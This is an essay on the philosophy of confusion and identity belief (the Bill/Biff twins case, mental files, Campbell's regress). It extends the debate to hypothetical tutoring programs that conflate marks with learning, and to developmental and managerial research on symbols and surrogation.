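
The two models differ on a case in which identical twins, Bill and Biff, trick an acquaintance, Ann, into thinking that they are one man called Phil. Ann has never seen the twins together and has spent the same amount of time with each, so neither has a better claim to be the person she calls Phil. Philosophers often describe such cases with the metaphor of a mental file, in which a thinker collects whatever she takes to be information about one thing. Ann puts everything she learns about either twin into a single file, labelled "Phil".

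On the Frege model, Ann's confusion consists in believing that Bill is Biff. Millikan denies that she can believe this, as does Joseph Camp in *Confusion* (2002). Unnsteinsson calls their reasoning the objection from unavailable representation. It covers the three things that "Phil" could refer to in Ann's thinking.

| If "Phil" refers to | "Phil is Phil" means | Why this is not the belief that Bill is Biff |
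|---|---|---|
| Bill only | Bill is Bill | Ann has no thought about Biff |
| Biff only | Biff is Biff | Ann has no thought about Bill |
| Bill and Biff together, as one scattered object | The pair is the pair | Ann has no thought about Bill that is not also her thought about Biff |

The third reading sounds odd, but it fits the fact that information from both men goes into the file. Even so, it doesn't give Ann the belief that Bill is Biff. To believe that, she would have to have one thought about Bill and another about Biff, and be disposed to treat them as thoughts about the same man. She might have had two such thoughts before the twins deceived her, but as things are she has only one.

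Millikan and Camp thus accept premise 2 and use it against premise 1. Ann is confused, but she lacks the representations that the identity belief would require, so her confusion cannot be that belief. In *Confusion and Explanation* (2024), Goodman mentions another common worry about the Frege model: puppies and small children can mistake two things for one, yet it seems implausible that they have beliefs about identity. She thinks this worry is hard to assess without knowing more about what having such beliefs requires, and she finds the objection from unavailable representation more compelling.

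### Beliefs that the thinker cannot represent

Unnsteinsson offers two replies. The first is that "Phil" may be ambiguous. If Ann sometimes uses it for Bill and sometimes for Biff without noticing, she has thoughts about each of them, and could even have an explicit belief that one is the other. He doesn't rely on this reply, because some philosophers doubt that symbols in the mind can be ambiguous the way words are.

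His main reply depends on separating the language of the confused thinker, Ann, from that of the theorist who describes her. Ann's language, which may be English or a system of internal symbols, contains "Phil". The theorist may mention "Phil" in quotation marks but must never use it, because anyone who uses it as Ann does shares her confusion. The theorist also needs unconfused counterparts for "Phil". These are "Bill" and "Biff", the terms Ann would probably switch to if she learned the truth.

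The objection is right that Ann could not use "Phil" to express the belief that Bill is Biff. But a theorist can still describe her, in the theorist's own terms, as having that belief. Unnsteinsson thinks this description is correct because it explains what she does. She hears that Bill has broken his arm, and when she next meets Biff she asks how the arm is healing. She would also say "this is that man I met on Tuesday" about one twin when her memory is of the other. People often explain behaviour this way. If Bella greets Biff with "Hi, Bill", we say she did so because she believes the man in front of her is Bill.

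The belief is implicit, meaning that no internal representation has it as its content. Unnsteinsson distinguishes two kinds of implicit belief. A derived belief follows quickly from explicit ones, as the belief that there are fewer than fifty planets follows from the belief that there are eight. A governing belief is more like a rule or bias that the mind follows when it moves from one explicit representation to another. Ann's belief is governing, since she couldn't work out from her explicit beliefs that Bill is Biff.

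He later called attitudes "profoundly implicit" if their holder lacks the resources to represent them. In *Mind and Action*, a blog post about his 2022 book *Talking About*, he gives the example of a person who believes that it will rain tomorrow but has no concept of degrees of belief. If beliefs do come in degrees, she might believe to degree 0.91 that it will rain, without being able to represent that she does. He doesn't endorse that theory of belief, and uses it only to show that a person can have an attitude she is unable to express. In *Confusion and Reference*, another post in the series, he calls it an overreaction to conclude from the twins that confusion is not a belief at all.

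Unnsteinsson therefore rejects premise 2 and keeps a version of premise 1 that covers implicit beliefs. On this view, a thinker who has only one representation for both X and Y can believe that X is Y, as long as a theorist with a separate term for each would best explain her behaviour by attributing that belief to her.

He goes further and argues that the Millikan model also needs identity beliefs. In his view, a theorist can explain what is wrong with Ann's file only by saying that it functions as if Bill and Biff were the same man, and this just means that Ann implicitly believes they are. But the dispute may then be merely verbal. Both sides would agree that Ann has one file, that its contents come from two men, and that she draws conclusions about one from facts about the other. They would disagree only about whether to call a file that works this way a "belief".

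Millikan has a principled reason for not calling this mistake a false belief. In their review of her book *On Clear and Confused Ideas*, Papineau and Shea (2002) explain that, for her, accepting an identity is something a thinker does to her own symbols. Logicians can often replace an axiom with a rule of inference without changing what a system can prove. Similarly, a mind that accepts "a = b" could just as well treat "a" and "b" as two copies of one symbol. On this view, there is no further fact about whether the mind has stored a belief or merged its symbols.

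Papineau and Shea point out that people do more with identities than accept or reject them. A person can wonder whether Bill is Biff, or suppose for the sake of argument that he is, without merging any files. Unnsteinsson uses this point to support the Frege model. The point is good evidence that thoughts about identity are real states and not just ways of organising symbols. But a person who wonders whether Bill is Biff normally has a file for each of them, so these cases don't show whether someone with only one file has an identity belief.

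### Campbell's regress

Goodman grants that theorists can attribute beliefs that the thinker cannot represent, but she doubts that these beliefs explain what Unnsteinsson wants them to. Her argument starts from thinkers who are not confused, because an account of confusion should come with a matching account of clear thought. Suppose Lana believes that Superman can fly and that Superman works at the *Daily Planet*, and concludes that someone who works there can fly. On Unnsteinsson's account, a third, implicit belief that Superman is Superman connects these two beliefs.

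Goodman's reason for rejecting this comes from an argument that the philosopher John Campbell published in 1987. It concerns the novelist George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans. Each of the four arguments below concludes that the author of *Middlemarch* was born in Nuneaton.

| First premise | Second premise | Added premise | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* | George Eliot was born in Nuneaton | None | Yes |
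| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* | Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton | None | No |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* | Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton | George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans | Yes |
| George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch* | Mary Ann Evans was born in Nuneaton | George Eliot is George Eliot | No |

All the premises are true, and they all concern the same woman. The referential content of a premise depends only on the things and properties it is about, not on how it picks them out. So the two added premises have the same referential content, which is that a certain woman is herself. Yet one repairs the argument and the other does not, so their referential content cannot explain the difference. Adding another identity premise doesn't help, because we can ask the same question about that premise, and so on without end.

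Something other than referential content therefore has to mark the premises as being about the same person. On paper, a repeated name does this. In a mind, a repeated symbol, a shared file or some other relation between thoughts could do it, and Goodman does not try to choose between them.

This creates a dilemma for implicit identity beliefs. If Lana's belief that Superman is Superman has only referential content, it cannot explain why she is entitled to combine her other two beliefs. If it also carries some mark that connects it with them, it could explain the inference, but the other two beliefs could just as well carry such a mark themselves, which would make the identity belief unnecessary. Making the belief implicit solves neither problem. Goodman concludes that confusion does not consist in identity beliefs, although she allows that there may be good reasons to attribute such beliefs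 in particular cases.

Unnsteinsson (2024), in *Inference and identity*, replies that he never took referential content to be the whole explanation. He claims only that identity beliefs are part of it. He also thinks the regress affects inferences written on a page, where a rule looks like one more line, but not inferences in a mind. A mind can follow a rule without representing it, as people probably do when they reason from "if p then q" and "p" to "q". An identity can be built into the mind in this way, or be an explicit premise that other rules operate on.

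He also explains how a mind could distinguish a = b from a = a even though they have the same referential content. The first has two different constituents, while the second repeats one, so different rules can apply to them. For example, a rule might allow the mind to infer from a = b that there are an x and a y such that x = y, written ∃x∃y(x = y), but to infer from a = a only ∃x(x = x).

This answers the regress, but it appeals to the structure of the thoughts and not only to what they are about. Repeating a symbol is one of the devices Goodman allows for marking two thoughts as about the same thing. Unnsteinsson has therefore accepted the second half of Goodman's dilemma, and he needs to show that an identity belief still explains something.

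He gives two arguments that it does. The first uses an invented word, "fregentical", for two things that are related in every possible way except by being identical, so that a thinker might file or track them together. From "a is F", "b is G" and "a is fregentical to b" it does not follow that something is both F and G. Only the identity of a and b would guarantee that. This is true, but for Goodman the shared file is how the mind holds the premises it already has, not a further premise.

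The second argument concerns what would have happened if the thinker's beliefs had been different. Suppose Lois Lane thinks that Superman and Clark Kent are two men, that Superman can fly and that Clark works at the *Planet*, and still concludes that someone who works there can fly. Her conclusion is true, but her beliefs don't justify it. If she had believed that Superman is Clark, the same inference would have been justified. So whether she reasons well depends partly on what she believes about identity.

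This is convincing about Lois, who has two files and could link them in response to evidence, but much less convincing about Ann. She has only one file, which already combines facts about both Bill and Biff, so she needs no link to draw conclusions about Biff from facts about Bill. If she learned the truth, she would have to split the file, and it is unclear what an identity belief would add to the description of her before the split. Goodman's objection is strongest when the thinker has a single representation, which are the cases premise 2 excludes.

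### Fred's ants

Camp rejects premise 1 for a more radical reason. His main example is Fred, who keeps an ant colony containing two big ants, Ant A and Ant B. Fred thinks there is only one big ant and calls it Charley. On Camp's view, people who call Fred confused are taking a paternalistic position on how to appraise his reasoning, not describing his mental state. They will count his arguments about Charley as valid whenever the same arguments would be valid for someone who had only one ant in mind, and they will not accuse him of using "Charley" in two senses.

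Camp also holds that what Fred says about Charley is neither true nor false. Validity then cannot mean preserving truth, so he replaces truth with the advice of two imaginary experts. One takes "Charley" to mean Ant A, and the other Ant B. Between them, the experts may answer yes, no, both or neither to each simple sentence. An argument is valid if its conclusion gets a yes whenever all its premises do, and gets a no only when at least one premise does.

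MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, finds a flaw in Camp's logic. Suppose Ant A is asleep while Ant B is eating. One expert accepts "Charley is asleep" and rejects "Charley is eating", and the other does the reverse. Both would reject "Charley is asleep and eating", but Camp's rules for "and" give that sentence both a yes and a no. MacFarlane tentatively suggests calling an argument valid if it preserves truth both when "Charley" means Ant A and when it means Ant B. This is more charitable to Fred than Camp's system, because all the ordinary rules of logic then hold for his reasoning, whereas some fail in Camp's.

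MacFarlane's more important criticism is of Camp's claim that confusion isn't mental. He agrees with Camp that being confused doesn't consist in believing falsehoods. But dyslexia doesn't consist in having particular beliefs either, and calling someone dyslexic still describes how her mind works. He thinks Fred's arguments are valid because Fred treats every use of "Charley" as a use of one name, which is a psychological fact. Fred has one file, in which he puts information from two ants. If he had two files and carelessly put facts about one ant into the file for the other, it would be fair to accuse him of using the name in two senses.

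MacFarlane has the stronger argument here. A charitable appraisal of Fred's reasoning needs a justification, and the single file provides one. On Camp's view, two people could agree on everything about how Fred's mind works and still disagree about whether he is confused, and no fact about Fred would settle it. If confusion is a fact about how a system organises information, we can look for it inside the system.

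### What the merged tutor gets wrong

None of these philosophers wrote about tutoring programs, so what follows extends their views to a case that they did not consider. The merged tutor resembles Ann, with an estimate of how well a pupil is doing in place of the "Phil" file. Suppose the estimate gives a weight of w to her marks and a weight of 1 − w to how well she explains a step in her own words, and suppose that her explanations reveal her learning accurately. Teaching a topic adds 10 marks and 10 units of learning, so it raises the estimate by 10 whatever the weight. Drilling adds 14 marks and 2 units of learning, so it raises the estimate by

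14w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 12w.

The tutor therefore prefers drilling when w is more than two thirds. If w is 0.75, for example, drilling raises the estimate by 11. The tutor uses that number to forecast marks, where the right answer is 14, and to decide whether the pupil understands enough to move on, where the right answer is 2, so no single number could be right for both.

With a weight of 0.5, drilling would raise the estimate by only 8, so the tutor would teach, even though it would still be using one estimate for two quantities. Merging the proxy with the goal therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue the proxy at the goal's expense.

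The philosophers' views lead to different descriptions of this program.

| View | Premise rejected | Why the merged tutor would be confused |
|---|---|---|
| Unnsteinsson | 2 | It implicitly believes that marks are learning |
| Millikan | 1 | Its estimate has the job of tracking one quantity and responds to two |
| Goodman | 1 | A shared representation, not a belief, would explain its inferences |
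| Camp | 1 | People appraise its reasoning as if marks and learning were one quantity |
| MacFarlane | 1 | One file receives information from two sources |

Nobody in the table accepts the whole argument, and all of them allow that the merged tutor could be called confused. The shared estimate seems to be enough to explain the program. Once a developer knows how the program computes and uses that estimate, she can predict every lesson it will choose. Attributing to the program a belief that marks are learning would not improve her predictions, which is Goodman's point about cases like Ann's.

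The mistaken tutor is more like Lois would be if she linked two files that belonged to different men. It reasons that drilling will add 14 points, that points are learning, and that drilling will therefore add 14 units of learning. The middle step plays the same role as the premise that George Eliot is Mary Ann Evans, except that it is false. Millikan might say that a program that always treats its two records as one has only one symbol, stored in two places. But a developer could delete the link and leave the mistaken tutor with two usable records. Giving the merged tutor two records would take further training, or at least some redesign, because it has no link to delete.

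Unnsteinsson's definition limits when we can attribute such an implicit belief, because it requires the thinker to have explicit attitudes about both of the things it confuses. The score-only tutor also drills, but it has no explicit attitudes about learning, so we can't explain its drilling by saying that it implicitly believes that marks are learning. Nor do we need that belief to explain the drilling, since the tutor's forecasts of marks already account for its choices. The conclusion of the argument against calling the merged tutor confused therefore still holds for systems that don't represent the goal at all, though not for systems that represent it only through a merged state.

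The knowing tutor can believe that marks and learning differ even if it has no state with that content. It correctly forecasts 14 of one and 2 of the other from the same lesson, which implies that they are different quantities. If the program can draw that conclusion, it has the belief in the derived sense, just as people believe that there are fewer than fifty planets. This answers the opposite worry, that the tutor might seem confused under a literal reading of Unnsteinsson's definition because it appears to lack the belief that the two are distinct.

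### From people to quantities

Ann's case concerns two men, whereas marks and learning are quantities, but there is some reason to think the arguments still apply. Millikan describes the central job of cognition as reidentifying properties and kinds as well as individuals. The philosopher Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" did not refer determinately to either of two quantities that later physicists learned to distinguish, so Newton seems to have used one word for both. Unnsteinsson sets that example aside because a whole scientific community shared the confusion, and he is interested in cases where somebody could have corrected the thinker. The tutor's developers have separate words for marks and learning, so in this respect their program's case is closer to Ann's than to Newton's.

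But two quantities can have equal values most of the time, whereas Bill cannot be Biff on most days of the week. Marks and learning both rise by 10 whenever the tutor teaches, so a program that never drilled could use one estimate for both without error, even though the two quantities are different. Similarly, *Separatory Confusion Does Not Corrupt* (Radulescu, 2025) describes an art critic who thinks that Francis Bacon the painter and Francis Bacon the philosopher were the same man. The mistake does no harm as long as the critic only discusses painting.

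Because quantities can agree without being identical, "the tutor thinks that marks are learning" can mean that the tutor takes them to be one quantity, that it takes them to be two quantities whose values are always equal, or that it takes marks to be a better guide to learning than they are. Only the first is an error about identity. The others are more like believing that the Earth is flat. Radulescu grants Unnsteinsson's claim that someone who believes this can still refer to the Earth. Likewise, a tutor that expects 14 units of learning from a drill may be thinking about learning and be wrong about how much there will be.

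MacFarlane's picture of one file with two sources also needs adjusting, because for quantities we have to look at how a system uses its estimate as well as what goes into it. Neither twin is evidence of what the other is like, so a file that contains information about both is a sign that something has gone wrong. Marks, however, are evidence of learning, and a tutor that combined them with explanations to get the best estimate of learning would be doing what any careful examiner does. The merged tutor's estimate is a merged representation because the tutor also uses it to forecast marks, which requires a different number.

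The last difference is in what counts as an error. Nobody is both Bill and Biff, so a file meant to track one man has failed if it tracks both. But the tutor's estimate may accurately track a blend of marks and learning, so it is wrong only if its purpose is to track something else. According to Papineau and Shea, Millikan takes the purpose of a mental mechanism to be whatever it was selected for doing, though she means her theory of concepts to be compatible with other accounts of purpose. Training selected the tutor's estimate because it helped to raise marks. On Millikan's own account, its purpose may therefore be to track marks, in which case a tutor that drilled too much would not be misrepresenting learning. If further training made its forecasts of marks fully accurate, w would rise to 1 and the merged tutor would become the score-only tutor, which cannot confuse marks with learning.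 To say that the estimate gets learning wrong, we would have to base its purpose on what the developers intended, or on its role in deciding when a pupil understands enough to move on.

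## Knowing that a measure stands for something else

The knowing tutor distinguishes marks from learning, but it may not represent that marks are meant to measure learning. It could treat the two as no more connected than a pupil's height and her handwriting. A good teacher also knows that a mark stands for what a pupil has learned, and that it can be wrong.

Four capacities are involved here, and a system can have some without the others:

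1. It can represent the proxy, such as marks.
2. It can represent the goal, such as learning.
3. It can link the two representations as being of one thing.
4. It can represent the proxy as a stand-in for the goal that may be wrong.

Conflation never requires a system to represent the proxy as a stand-in. The mistaken tutor needs only the first three capacities, and the merged tutor doesn't need the third. Avoiding conflation doesn't require the idea of a stand-in either, since neither the score-only tutor nor the knowing tutor needs it.

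A system can even use the proxy as evidence without representing it as a stand-in. A program could learn that each mark gained by teaching comes with one unit of learning, and each mark gained by drilling with a seventh of a unit. It could then estimate learning accurately, much as a farmer might forecast rain from low-flying swallows without thinking that swallows exist to forecast rain. Suppose a new kind of lesson raises a pupil's marks by 12 while her explanations hardly improve. A tutor that represents marks as a measure of learning can conclude that the test overstates what she knows, and look for a better test. A tutor that uses marks only as evidence can register that the marks rose more than the explanations improved, but it has no reason to call the marks wrong.

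These capacities are hard to study separately in adults, who have all of them. Young children seem to acquire them at different times, so psychologists can observe what a child does when some are missing.

### Finding a toy with a model

The developmental psychologist Judy DeLoache tested children with a scale model of a room. An adult first holds each piece of miniature furniture against its full-size counterpart and points out the match. The child then watches her hide a miniature toy dog in the model, for example under a tiny cushion. She explains that she will hide a bigger dog in the same place in the real room, and then asks the child to find it. *Dual Representation and Young Children's Use of Scale Models* (DeLoache, 2000) reports that three-year-olds go straight to the right place on 75–90% of trials, while children only six months younger do so on 15–20%. When the younger children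 go back to the model, they usually find the small dog at once, so they have not forgotten where it was hidden.

DeLoache thinks the task is hard because it requires dual representation. A child has to represent the model as an object and also represent its relation to the room. If she is right, the task should get harder as the model becomes more interesting as a toy. When DeLoache put the model behind a window, where 2½-year-olds could see it but not touch it, they found the big dog 54% of the time, compared with 28% for an earlier group that had the model in reach. When she repeated the comparison with two new groups, the figures were 48% and 13%. She also let some three-year-olds play with the model for five to ten minutes before the test. They succeeded on only 44% of trials, compared with 75% for an earlier group that had not played with it. The groups were small, with 8 to 16 children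 each, but the results are striking because getting to know the materials usually helps children.

A 2½-year-old who fails this test searches the room eagerly but doesn't use what she saw in the model to decide where to look. She represents the model and the room as separate things but doesn't understand that she can learn about one from the other.

Sharon and DeLoache (2003), in *The role of perseveration in children's symbolic understanding and skill*, concluded from two studies that poor self-control contributes very little to the younger children's errors. Nearly half of these children's searches after the first trial are returns to the last place where they found the dog, so they might understand the model but be unable to stop themselves from going back. If that were the problem, they should have done well on the first trial, when there was no earlier hiding place to return to, and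 they should have corrected many of their mistakes. The first study pooled results from 129 children in 13 groups. Only 29% were right on the first trial, and the children corrected only 8% of their wrong searches in the room without prompting, compared with 43% in the model, where they remembered the hiding place. In the second study, the experimenters made it obvious that the previous hiding place was now empty, for example by turning a basket on its side. The children seem to go back to the old place because they have no better idea where to look.

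### Believing that the model is the room

In *The Credible Shrinking Room* (1997), DeLoache, Miller and Rosengren removed the need to treat the model as a symbol by persuading 2½-year-olds that a machine could shrink things. According to *Higher cognitive abilities*, the experimenter first demonstrated the machine on a troll doll. She and the child listened from another room to the noises the machine supposedly made while working, then came back to find a tiny troll. The machine then "shrank" a large tent-like room where the child had seen the experimenter hide a toy, and the child returned to find the model in its place. Children who believed this story were much better at finding the miniature toy than children of the same age who had to use the model as a symbol.

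DeLoache's explanation is that the story made dual representation unnecessary, because children who believed the model was the room didn't have to understand it as standing for the room. Both groups of children were the same age and had to draw much the same inference about where the toy was, so the result is good evidence that mistaking a stand-in for the thing itself can require less than representing it as a stand-in.

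The result doesn't show that identity beliefs are easy. The children believed that the small room in front of them was the big room they had seen earlier, but they could believe this without linking two representations. When a woman's car comes back from the garage in a new colour, she changes the colour in what she already believes about her car, rather than linking one car with another. The children could have kept a single representation of the room in the same way and changed its size. They would then have been confused in the way that the merged tutor is, with one representation covering two things. This mistake helped them find the toy because the model matched the room, and it would have misled them if the model had been inaccurate.

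In *Mindful of Symbols*, a Scientific American article for general readers, DeLoache writes that young children often conflate a real item with its symbol. She reports that infants often try to pick pictured objects up off the page, and that they stop doing this in their second year. Sharon, writing alone, reports that most three-year-olds in one case thought a balloon on television would float out if someone took the top off the set. She distinguishes mistakes like these, about which properties a symbol shares with its referent, from a failure to notice that there is a symbol at all. Only the first kind of mistake looks like conflation, and the 2½-year-olds in DeLoache's standard task make the second.

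People can also treat one thing as another without confusing them. Well before the age of 2½, children use a banana as a telephone or a block of wood as a boat. DeLoache points out that a child who pretends a cardboard circle is a cookie still has to know enough about the circle not to bite it. So a system that treats a proxy as the goal has not necessarily confused the two. To tell, we need to know whether anything in the system distinguishes them when the difference matters.

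DeLoache mentions an experiment in which chimpanzees saw two displays of treats and received the one they did not choose. They kept choosing the larger display, so they received the smaller one. When numerals replaced the treats, chimpanzees that had learned to use numbers readily chose the smaller numeral and got more food. They used the numerals as information about food without responding to them as food.

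### One key that looked like two

Perner, Mauer and Hildenbrand (2011), in *Identity*, tested when children can use a link between two representations. In one story, an experimenter helped a zookeeper find the right keys. She took a key from a dish, showed that it opened the snake's cage, put a green marker on one side and returned it to the dish. She then picked out what looked like a different key, which opened the lion's cage, and put a yellow marker on it. It was the same key with its blank side up. The experimenter pretended to notice the green marker on the back, let the child inspect the key, and said the yellow key was the same as the green one. Finally, she laid it down with the green side up and asked whether it opened the lion's cage.

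In a control version, the experimenter used the key on the snake's cage, then turned it over and used it on the lion's cage without returning it to the dish, so the child could see that there was only one key. The final questions were the same, but significantly more of the 41 children, aged three to five, answered them all correctly. The three-year-olds therefore had little trouble with the idea that one key can open two cages, except when they had first thought of it as two keys. As in the shrinking-room story, a child in the control version could keep one representation and add to it.

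A second experiment tested 78 children with a different kind of story. A man in ordinary clothes, introduced as the firefighter, went into a fire station. A boy then arrived with a lost bag and learned that it belonged to Mr Müller, and that Mr Müller was the firefighter. When two men came to the door, the child had to say whose bag it was. Half of the children answered correctly in both of these stories, while 86% answered correctly in both control stories. In one control, the boy learned simply that the bag belonged to the firefighter, so children had to remember who the firefighter was but did not have to connect two descriptions of the same man.

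Perner and colleagues also gave the children false-belief tests. Laura puts her book in a green box, and her brother moves it to a yellow box while she is away. A child who understands false belief predicts that Laura will look in the green box, but three-year-olds typically say she will look where the book really is. Children who did well on these tests also tended to do well on the identity stories. The correlation was 0.57 in the first experiment and 0.68 in the second. It fell to 0.39 in the first after allowing for age, and to 0.50 in the second after allowing for age and verbal intelligence, but remained significant.

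It isn't obvious why these abilities go together, since the story about the keys does not ask the child to predict what anybody thinks. Perner and colleagues argue that both depend on separating what a thought is about from how it presents that thing, a distinction they take from Frege. For someone who attends only to what the words refer to, "the yellow key is the green key" is as uninformative as "George Eliot is George Eliot". Similarly, Laura and the child can both think about the book's location, but Laura takes it to be the green box and the child takes it to be the yellow one. Children find a signpost that points the wrong way about as hard to understand as a false belief. A signpost has no beliefs, so this suggests that children have difficulty with representations in general and not only with minds. It also makes the finding more relevant to proxies, since a wrong signpost is much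 like a test that gives the wrong mark.

### Two ways of linking files

*Mental files and belief* (Perner, Huemer and Leahy, 2015) explains these results with mental files, the metaphor philosophers use for confused thinkers like Ann. On this account, a child opens a new file for each way of thinking about an object. If she thinks of a rubber die both as a die and as an eraser, she has two files about one thing. A horizontal link marks the files as about the same object and lets information pass freely between them.

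The child opens another kind of file to keep track of what someone else believes. Suppose a puppet called Susi sees a ball go into one box, and someone moves it to another while she is away. The child's own file gives the ball's new location, and her file for Susi gives the old one. A vertical link marks both files as about the same ball but restricts what can pass between them, so Susi's outdated belief doesn't replace what the child knows.

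Perner, Huemer and Leahy suggest that children become able to make both kinds of link at about four, which would explain why they start to understand identity statements and false beliefs at around the same age. Perner and Leahy (2015), in *Mental Files in Development*, add that a younger child can have two files about one object but cannot yet represent that both are about the same object. On this view, a three-year-old who fails the key test has two files for one thing, which is the opposite of the merged tutor's problem of having one estimate for two things.

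The account extends naturally to measures, although it was not meant for them. The mistaken tutor has a horizontal link between marks and learning, so whatever enters one record also enters the other. A tutor that represented marks as a fallible measure would need something more like a vertical link. It could record that a pupil's learning is 14 according to the test, and separately that her learning has risen by 2, and it would treat both as claims about the same quantity. The knowing tutor doesn't need either kind of link.

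Recognising that somebody else has linked two things is harder still. Perner, Huemer and Leahy showed 51 children aged 3½ to 7 a ball that was also a rattle, then, in front of a puppet, called it a rattle while moving it to a second box. If the puppet didn't know that the ball was a rattle, children who understood false belief correctly said that she would look for the ball in the first box. But many gave the same answer when the puppet had learned that the ball and the rattle were one object, although she should then have looked in the second box. These mistakes stopped once children could also reason about beliefs about beliefs, at around six. Perner, Huemer and Leahy propose that the younger children open files for the puppet but do not copy the horizontal link into them.

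### How much the children's ages show

One reason to be careful about inferring a fixed order of capacities from these ages is that using a model may not require any understanding of representation. A person can find the bathroom in a neighbour's house because it has the same plan as their own, even though neither house represents the other. Sayer and Doherty, in *Understanding of spatial correspondence does not contribute to representational understanding*, tested 175 children with pairs of model rooms, a false-belief test and a task in which they copied the layout of some toys. In their first experiment, children under four found a hidden sticker on an average of 2.75 out of 3 trials when its hiding place was the only piece of furniture of its kind, but on only 1.69 when it was under one of three identical chairs.

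After allowing for age, success with the identical chairs correlated with success at copying layouts (0.43) but not significantly with understanding false belief (0.18). Sayer and Doherty also told some children explicitly that a small room showed where things were in a big room, but this made no detectable difference. The model in DeLoache's task was always accurate, and their results suggest that children can use a model by matching furniture or layouts, without representing it as something that could be wrong.

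The link between identity and false belief is also disputed. Horowitz (2015), in *Mistaken Identity*, suspected that the firefighter story misleads children, who tend to assume that a new name refers to a new person. She reordered the story so that the child first met Mr Smith, then learned that he was the firefighter, and later that the bag belonged to the firefighter. Half of the 26 four- and five-year-olds passed this version and failed the original, while 12% did the reverse. Horowitz also found no significant correlation between the original identity task and false belief in her sample of 45 children.

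Her sample was much smaller than the one in Perner and colleagues' second experiment, so her failure to find a correlation is not strong evidence against the one they found. The effect of the new order is harder to dismiss, but the file account can explain it. A child who has just met Mr Smith can add "firefighter" to his file without needing a second file or a link. The result may therefore show that updating one representation is easier than connecting two.

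Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, review experiments that record infants' spontaneous responses instead of asking them questions. They argue that children in their second year can already attribute false beliefs, including ones about identity. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants' to children's appreciation of belief*, reply that these responses reflect implicit knowledge of regularities in how people behave. If Baillargeon and colleagues are right, children may develop the ability to answer questions about beliefs at four, but the ability to represent them earlier.

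The age at which children pass the model task isn't fixed. At 2½, they find the toy nearly 80% of the time if an adult points to its hiding place in a picture, which is less interesting as an object than a model. DeLoache, Simcock and Marzolf found in *Transfer by Very Young Children in the Symbolic Retrieval Task* that experience with an easier symbolic task improves 2½-year-olds' performance on a harder one.

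The most useful evidence therefore comes from comparisons between children of the same age. Children who can't yet use a model as a symbol can find the toy if they believe the model is the room itself, and many who can't use an identity statement know that one key can open two cages. So having one representation for two things requires less than representing one of them as a stand-in for the other, and linking two representations requires more than having one. Using a stand-in also seems easier than understanding a stated identity, since three-year-olds do well with models and badly with the keys. But these are different tasks, and recognising that a stand-in is wrong may be no easier than understanding an identity, since false signposts, false beliefs and identity statements all become easier at around four.

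### Managers and their measures

Adults know that a customer satisfaction score is supposed to indicate how happy customers are, and that it can mislead, but they sometimes act as if only the score mattered. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. They defined it as managers failing to fully appreciate that measures merely represent a strategic aim, and acting as though the measures were the aim.

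Choi and colleagues ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation. The results supported their predictions that managers would surrogate most when their pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim, and less when it depended on several measures of the same aim.

Pay complicates the interpretation, because a manager who earns a bonus for high satisfaction scores has a good reason to pursue them even if she knows that they aren't the same as happy customers. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the presence of a measure is enough to make managers surrogate, even when their pay doesn't depend on it. Bonuses can make surrogation worse, but they can't be the whole explanation. The study also supported the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than not surrogating.

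Familiar examples of surrogation often confuse it with knowingly pursuing a measure. UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* cites the American bank Wells Fargo, which emphasised the number of accounts per customer and ended up with 3.5 million unauthorised accounts. Staff who opened accounts that customers had not asked for can hardly have thought they were serving them well. Hanoi's rat farmers likewise did not confuse tails with pest control. A better example of surrogation would be an executive who took the rising number of accounts as proof that the bank's strategy was working.

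Choi, Hecht and Tayler also studied what reduces surrogation, in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013). Managers who took part in choosing the firm's strategy surrogated less. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no detectable effect. This suggests that commitment to the strategy, rather than deliberation alone, reduces surrogation, although the null result doesn't prove that deliberation never helps.

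### Identity, substitution or neglect

UNSW BusinessThink reports another experiment, by Mandy Cheng, Linda Chang and Kelly Wang, in which managers surrogated less when they were free to change their performance measures. The researchers say managers sometimes mistakenly think measures and strategy "are the same thing". They also say managers forget that measures are imperfect, and focus on them because they are easier to understand than the strategy. Only the first of these three explanations describes a belief that the measure and the strategy are identical.

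Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. It occurs when a person answers an easier question in place of a hard one, usually without noticing. For example, someone who wants to know how common plane crashes are may judge by how easily she can think of one. Nobody believes that the number of crashes is the same thing as the ease of recalling them. Similarly, a manager who asks which plan would delight customers, and answers by working out which would raise the satisfaction score, doesn't need to believe that delight is a score.

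Mere neglect involves even less. The manager knows that the higher-scoring plan would do less for customers, but she doesn't think about customers when she chooses. Unlike the score-only tutor, she represents the goal, but for the moment she decides as that tutor does.

All three explanations can account for the effect of using several measures. Managers would find it harder to believe that delight is identical to a satisfaction score if the firm also measured delight by complaints and repeat purchases. Using several measures also leaves no single easy question to answer in place of the hard one, and it may remind managers that all the measures are supposed to indicate something else. The finding about mental effort somewhat supports substitution or neglect, since both save effort by definition, but treating two things as one could save effort too. Cheng, Chang and Wang think that freedom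 to change the measures works because it makes managers recognise that measures and strategy are different things, but it could equally work by reminding managers of a difference they already knew about.

A better experiment would measure both what managers choose and what they expect to happen to the goal. Suppose one plan would add 14 points to a satisfaction score but only 2 to an independent measure of customers' happiness, another plan would add 10 to each, and the managers see enough evidence to work this out. The explanations then make different predictions about a manager who chooses the first plan.

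| Explanation | How much happier she expects customers to be | If someone reminds her of the goal | If a typing error adds 5 points to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity belief | About 14 | She keeps the plan | She thinks customers are happier |
| Attribute substitution | About 14 at first, nearer 2 on reflection | She may think again | She sees that nothing has changed for customers |
| Neglect | About 2 | She changes the plan | She sees that nothing has changed for customers |
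| Knowing pursuit | About 2 | She keeps the plan | She sees that nothing has changed for customers |

Asking managers about customers' happiness may remind them of the goal, so the experimenters should ask some managers before they choose a plan and others only afterwards. The typing error is useful because it changes the score without changing how happy customers are. A manager who merely trusts the score too much would also expect customers to be about 14 points happier under the first plan, but she would not expect a typing error to make them happier.

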